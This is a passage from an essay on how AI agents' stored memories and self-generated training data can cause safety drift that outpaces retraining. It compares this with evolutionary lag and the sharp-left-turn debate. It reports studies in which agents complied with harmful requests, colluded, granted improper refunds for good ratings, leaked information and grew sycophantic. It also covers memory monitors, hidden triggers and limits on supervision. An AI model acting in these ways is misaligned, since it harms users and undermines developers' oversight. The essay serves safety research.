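In the genetic example, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations per generation and a correction fraction of 0.02 gave a lag of 2.5 standard deviations. If each retraining removed half the lag, the same shift per cycle would produce a lag of 0.1. The agents would have to drift 25 times as fast, by 1.25 standard deviations per cycle, to end up as far off target as the genetic population. The developer would also see the lag's final size sooner, because the lag would come within 5 per cent of it after five retrainings, compared with about 148 generations in the genetic case.

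The 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody has measured c for an AI system in use, and it is really a product of two things:

c = share of the lag that training and tests expose × share of the exposed lag that retraining removes

Suppose retraining removes half of the lag that the developer's data expose, but the data expose only 4 per cent of the total lag. Then c is 0.02, no better than in the genetic example. If the knowledge store is left out of both training and testing, c is zero, apart from anything the new weights fix by accident. The lag then grows by k in every cycle, even if the model improves on every test the developer runs.

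AI knowledge could easily outrun retraining in this way. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests of agents with memory typically cover a single task, whereas an agent in use may carry notes from months of unrelated work. Also, the company that trains a model often doesn't hold the notes and may have no access to them, while the company that does hold them may be unable to retrain the model.

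### Does stored experience make agents less safe?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on real software bugs for three rounds and store the strategies it found. They then asked it to write harmful software. Without the stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and carried out 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent and carried out 20.6 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

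The stored strategies also made the prompt longer, which could have distracted the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents built on seven models experience from harmless tasks only, then tried them on harmful ones. In one test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37 to 51 per cent with the stored experience, but only to 38 per cent with general instructions of the same length. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the stored experience.

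The smaller differences in this study may be noise. The longer instructions alone lowered Claude's unsafe rate on household tasks from 30.1 to 26.8 per cent, for no obvious reason. But in the experiments where agents used a fixed set of stored routines, the unsafe rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because notes from successful work explain how to get things done but rarely when to stop. A note on how to light a stove is harmless in ordinary use, but a household robot could follow it when somebody asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at once made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Adding experience of refusing harmful tasks helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

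Such drift is harder to detect in a real deployment, because the work also changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

The researchers separated the two effects by saving copies of an agent's memory at several stages and giving each copy the same set of requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. The rate of these violations rose as memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that keep their notes in ordinary files. Shuffling the order of the earlier tasks made little difference, so the content of the memory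 mattered more than the order in which it was added.

This method counts the violations that memory causes but not those it prevents, so it can't show the net effect. At least one agent had also already failed on many of the requests. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates.

Drift can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It seemed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, which a formula with a constant k would not have predicted. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

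*SEABench* (2026) criticizes earlier research for relying on ready-made tests that miss slow effects and effects that depend on context. If it is right, the numbers above could be too low for long deployments. They could also be too high for ordinary deployments, in which few people ask an agent to write harmful software.

### The same number of rounds, opposite results

The best evidence against a universal critical ratio comes from a game in which eight agents decided whether to collude. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave each agent one unit of capital. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw the others' choices and the results.

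The researchers had first trained the model against collusion. In the version that required four colluders, this lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 or 35.7 per cent, depending on the training method. But when two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others and collusion spread. When the game required six or eight, early failures discouraged it, often until almost nobody colluded. The model, the training and the number of rounds were the same, so the number of rounds of copying per retraining was too. The results differed because the agents' experience rewarded colluding in the first case and not colluding in the second.

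Another of their experiments lets us calculate a ratio for a single behaviour. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematical problems, then let it gather experience of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and measured how often it still used the tool on hard ones.

| Version of the model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, start and end |
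|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Trained with a reward for correct answers and tool use | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |

The second training method raised tool use by 12.1 points, and five rounds of experience then lowered it by 40.1, a change about 3.3 times as large. For the first method, the ratio is about 2.2. Both ratios are far below Perreault's 40, yet experience removed all of the increase from training. The setting made this easy because the model was small and the agents learned only from problems that didn't need the tool.

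Training held up better in a third experiment, in which two groups of agents bargained over a number that one group wanted to raise and the other wanted to lower. Over six rounds, agents trained to stick to their group's side rarely departed from it, while untrained agents did so more and more often.

### Why correction could be stronger than selection

A developer can train on the behaviour itself, which selection cannot do. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method in which a model starts from a written statement of how it should behave, invents its own training tasks and grades its own attempts. With only one attempt per starting scenario, training lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour on one test from 79.1 to 9.8 per cent. That is a reduction of about 88 per cent, and a correction fraction of 0.88 would keep the lag in the example under 0.06.

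But SIGMA corrected faults that the model had from the start, not habits from months of stored notes. Tests can also miss faults. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common training fixes can leave a model well behaved in general but misaligned when the context contains some trigger. If that trigger appears in an agent's notes but not in the tests, the developer will overestimate c.

Someone can also delete the store without any retraining, which removes the lag that exists only in the notes. Selection cannot erase a population's customs in this way. Deletion also removes useful lessons, but that would often be a small loss, because memory helped little in many of the tests described earlier.

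Finding and deleting only the harmful notes is much harder. A hundred agents that each write one note an hour produce 2,400 a day. If a person needs two minutes per note, reading them takes 80 hours, or a full working day for ten people. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that the content of a note doesn't reveal whether it causes bad behaviour, so a reader could delete suspicious notes that have no effect and miss harmless-looking ones that do. The reliable test is to neutralise one note, run the task again and see what changes, but doing this for every note an agent retrieves takes too long while the agent is working.

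AI reviewers could read faster, but they miss things too. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69 per cent of the time, but nearly a third still got through. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), agents usually store procedures without checking them first, and explicit rules for retiring outdated ones are rare.

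A more promising approach is to check only the notes that an agent has just retrieved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the notes before the agent answers. It can then remove the suspect notes or make the agent answer without memory. In two tests, the monitor caught 97.0 and 98.4 per cent of the violations. Those figures don't account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Still, such a check can act at once, as an evolved dislike of bitter food does, even if the slower process that shaped it rarely runs.

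When Shao and colleagues added a sentence to their coding agent's prompt telling it to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent. This removed 37.5 per cent of the increase that memory had caused. The same instruction restored only 28 per cent of the lost refusals. These figures are the closest we have to measurements of c, but they describe a single change to a prompt, and nobody knows whether repeating such changes would keep removing the same share.

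Finally, a developer can retrain early. If the agents drift at a steady rate, halving the retraining interval halves k, and the lag falls from 0.1 to 0.05 as long as c stays at 0.5. But a shorter interval leaves less time to collect data, and if c dropped to 0.25, the lag would return to 0.1. Retraining also costs money and requires new tests, so a company is unlikely to do it early unless it has noticed a problem. In the refund example, no problem was noticeable until shortly before the collapse.

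### When the agents' work becomes training data

So far, retraining has pulled behaviour back towards a target that the developer chose. But developers also want to keep what their agents have learned, and an obvious way is to train the next model on the agents' work. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes such a system. It improves the software around a model, runs the model with the improved software, and trains the model on the records of successful attempts, so that the model needs less help from the software next time.

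Deleting the notes no longer removes what the agents learned, because the weights now contain it too. If the agents have picked up a bad habit that doesn't stop them from completing tasks, the filter for success will let it through. Suppose training on agents' work puts back a share m of the lag. The net correction is then c − m, and

lag = k / (c − m)

With c at 0.5 and m at 0.4, the lag in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If m is larger than c, each retraining increases the lag, even if the agents have stopped drifting. Nobody has measured m either, but several experiments suggest it can be above zero.

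In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on records of other models doing tasks under harmless instructions. In a later test, the trained model leaked information in 11.0 per cent of cases if Claude had produced the records and 15.5 per cent if Gemini had, compared with 4.6 per cent without this training. Blackmail stayed near zero. The instructions and tasks were the same for both sets of records, so something in how each model did the tasks must have affected the result.

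*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a more direct transfer. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences had made it misaligned in unrelated ways. The researchers had this model describe itself, then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-4.1 on the descriptions. The copy became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect, so training on self-descriptions was unlikely to be harmful in itself.

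Training on a model's own output can also correct faults, though the same retraining can have a positive net correction for one fault and a negative one for another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models to misbehave, had them label new examples with methods that favour consistent answers, and retrained them on the labels. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80 per cent of runs. Every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs.

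Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in every model they tested that had trained on data it generated. The data contained nothing openly harmful, and in the models they tracked during training, safety fell gradually. A computer-using agent that trained on its own practice stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

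Frequent retraining therefore doesn't guarantee control. A company that trained on its agents' work every few hours would have a very low ratio of copying rounds to retrainings, but each retraining might copy more of the drift into the weights.

### Does knowing the cause make the human case irrelevant?

Pope thinks human history has nothing to contribute, which may seem to follow if c, k and m have to come from AI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that an event can still be evidence about other cases when we understand why it happened. Otherwise, we would have to discard most historical comparisons.

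He asks us to suppose that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and that people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible. We would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what really happened must be at least somewhat worrying.

Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible. It would contradict nearly everything he believes about how optimising processes gain abilities, so he can't say what he would conclude in it. He adds that most facts give no information about most other facts, just as the dust on his pillow gives none about North Korea's nuclear programme.

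Mowshowitz and Pope can both be right. Suppose somebody gives a sharp left turn in AI a 20 per cent chance, but would give it no chance in Mowshowitz's imaginary world. If they thought that world had only a 1 per cent chance of being real, learning that it isn't raises their estimate from 20 to about 20.2 per cent. The human case is then evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but so weak that ignoring it makes little difference to Pope's estimate. If they thought the imaginary world had an even chance of being real, their estimate would have to rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

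Pope models the causes of each case separately and carries over only what they share. For example, stronger optimisation produces more progress in both. In AI this predicts that existing trends will continue, but in human history it predicts a jump, because culture suddenly put much more learning to use. The lag formula likewise applies to both cases, but the human values of k and c are no evidence of their values in AI.

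Mowshowitz also questions Pope's second condition, which requires the inner process to be billions of times more powerful than the outer one. He argues that it would be enough for the outer process to be too weak to control the inner one. If so, no particular ratio is necessary. Pope's conditions cover only a repeat of the human mechanism, so they don't specify how much power any other mechanism would need.

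Mowshowitz does think speed matters. He argues that when culture changed slowly, groups that discouraged having children, such as monastic orders, stayed small. Now that culture changes faster relative to human lifetimes, far more people live in cultures with very few births. In the formula, k has grown more than c.

### Learning without supervision

Steven Byrnes thinks the important question is whether AI systems can learn autonomously. In a comment on Pope's post, he imagined locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

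In his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes explains that such progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. A machine can easily select good ideas in chess, where the rules determine who won, or in formal mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Running a business or planning a war has no such automatic check. People still make progress in these areas because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice.

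When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought that publicly available models didn't have this combination to any significant degree, partly because they couldn't remove a mistaken belief from their permanent knowledge. Agents that edit a knowledge store can now do something like removing a mistaken belief. But in many of the experiments described earlier, agents kept plausible notes that turned out to be wrong, which suggests that selection is still a weakness.

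Byrnes expects a system with all three abilities to be hard to control because it keeps changing its own situation, as people did by inventing ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. An AI that invents new options would face choices its training never covered. A correction fraction measured on last year's behaviour might then be useless for this year's.

To make the comparison closer to AI, Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds human brains 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns today, much of what people do and want surprises her. This outcome doesn't depend on the timescale ratio. Nothing corrected people while Ev was away, so c was zero, and even slow learning would eventually have led to behavior and desires she hadn't planned.

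AI developers don't have to leave, and Byrnes accepts that this is an important difference, particularly if they can watch a system while it works. He has less faith in tests before release, because a system that keeps learning will have ideas that the tests didn't cover. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* draws the same lesson from his story, that the danger depends on how closely a system is supervised and not necessarily on generations. But close supervision conflicts with what many companies want. As Byrnes points out, an AI chief executive would be no use unless it could keep working out new things in areas that nobody had foreseen.

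A commenter on Byrnes's review was more optimistic, arguing that if progress stays gradual, developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the training data or the written rules. Byrnes paraphrased this, admittedly uncharitably, as the claim that a sharp left turn will never happen because it hasn't happened yet. The commenter's argument is stronger than that, because past corrections are some evidence about future ones, as long as the faults stay visible and the drift doesn't suddenly accelerate. The commenter conceded that AI systems improving themselves, especially with no human involved, could undermine the argument.

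Speed still matters on Byrnes's view, because supervision takes time. A person can question a dozen new ideas a day, but not 2,400. If agents learn faster than anyone can check, their owner has to slow them down, trust automatic checks or stop looking at most of what they learn.
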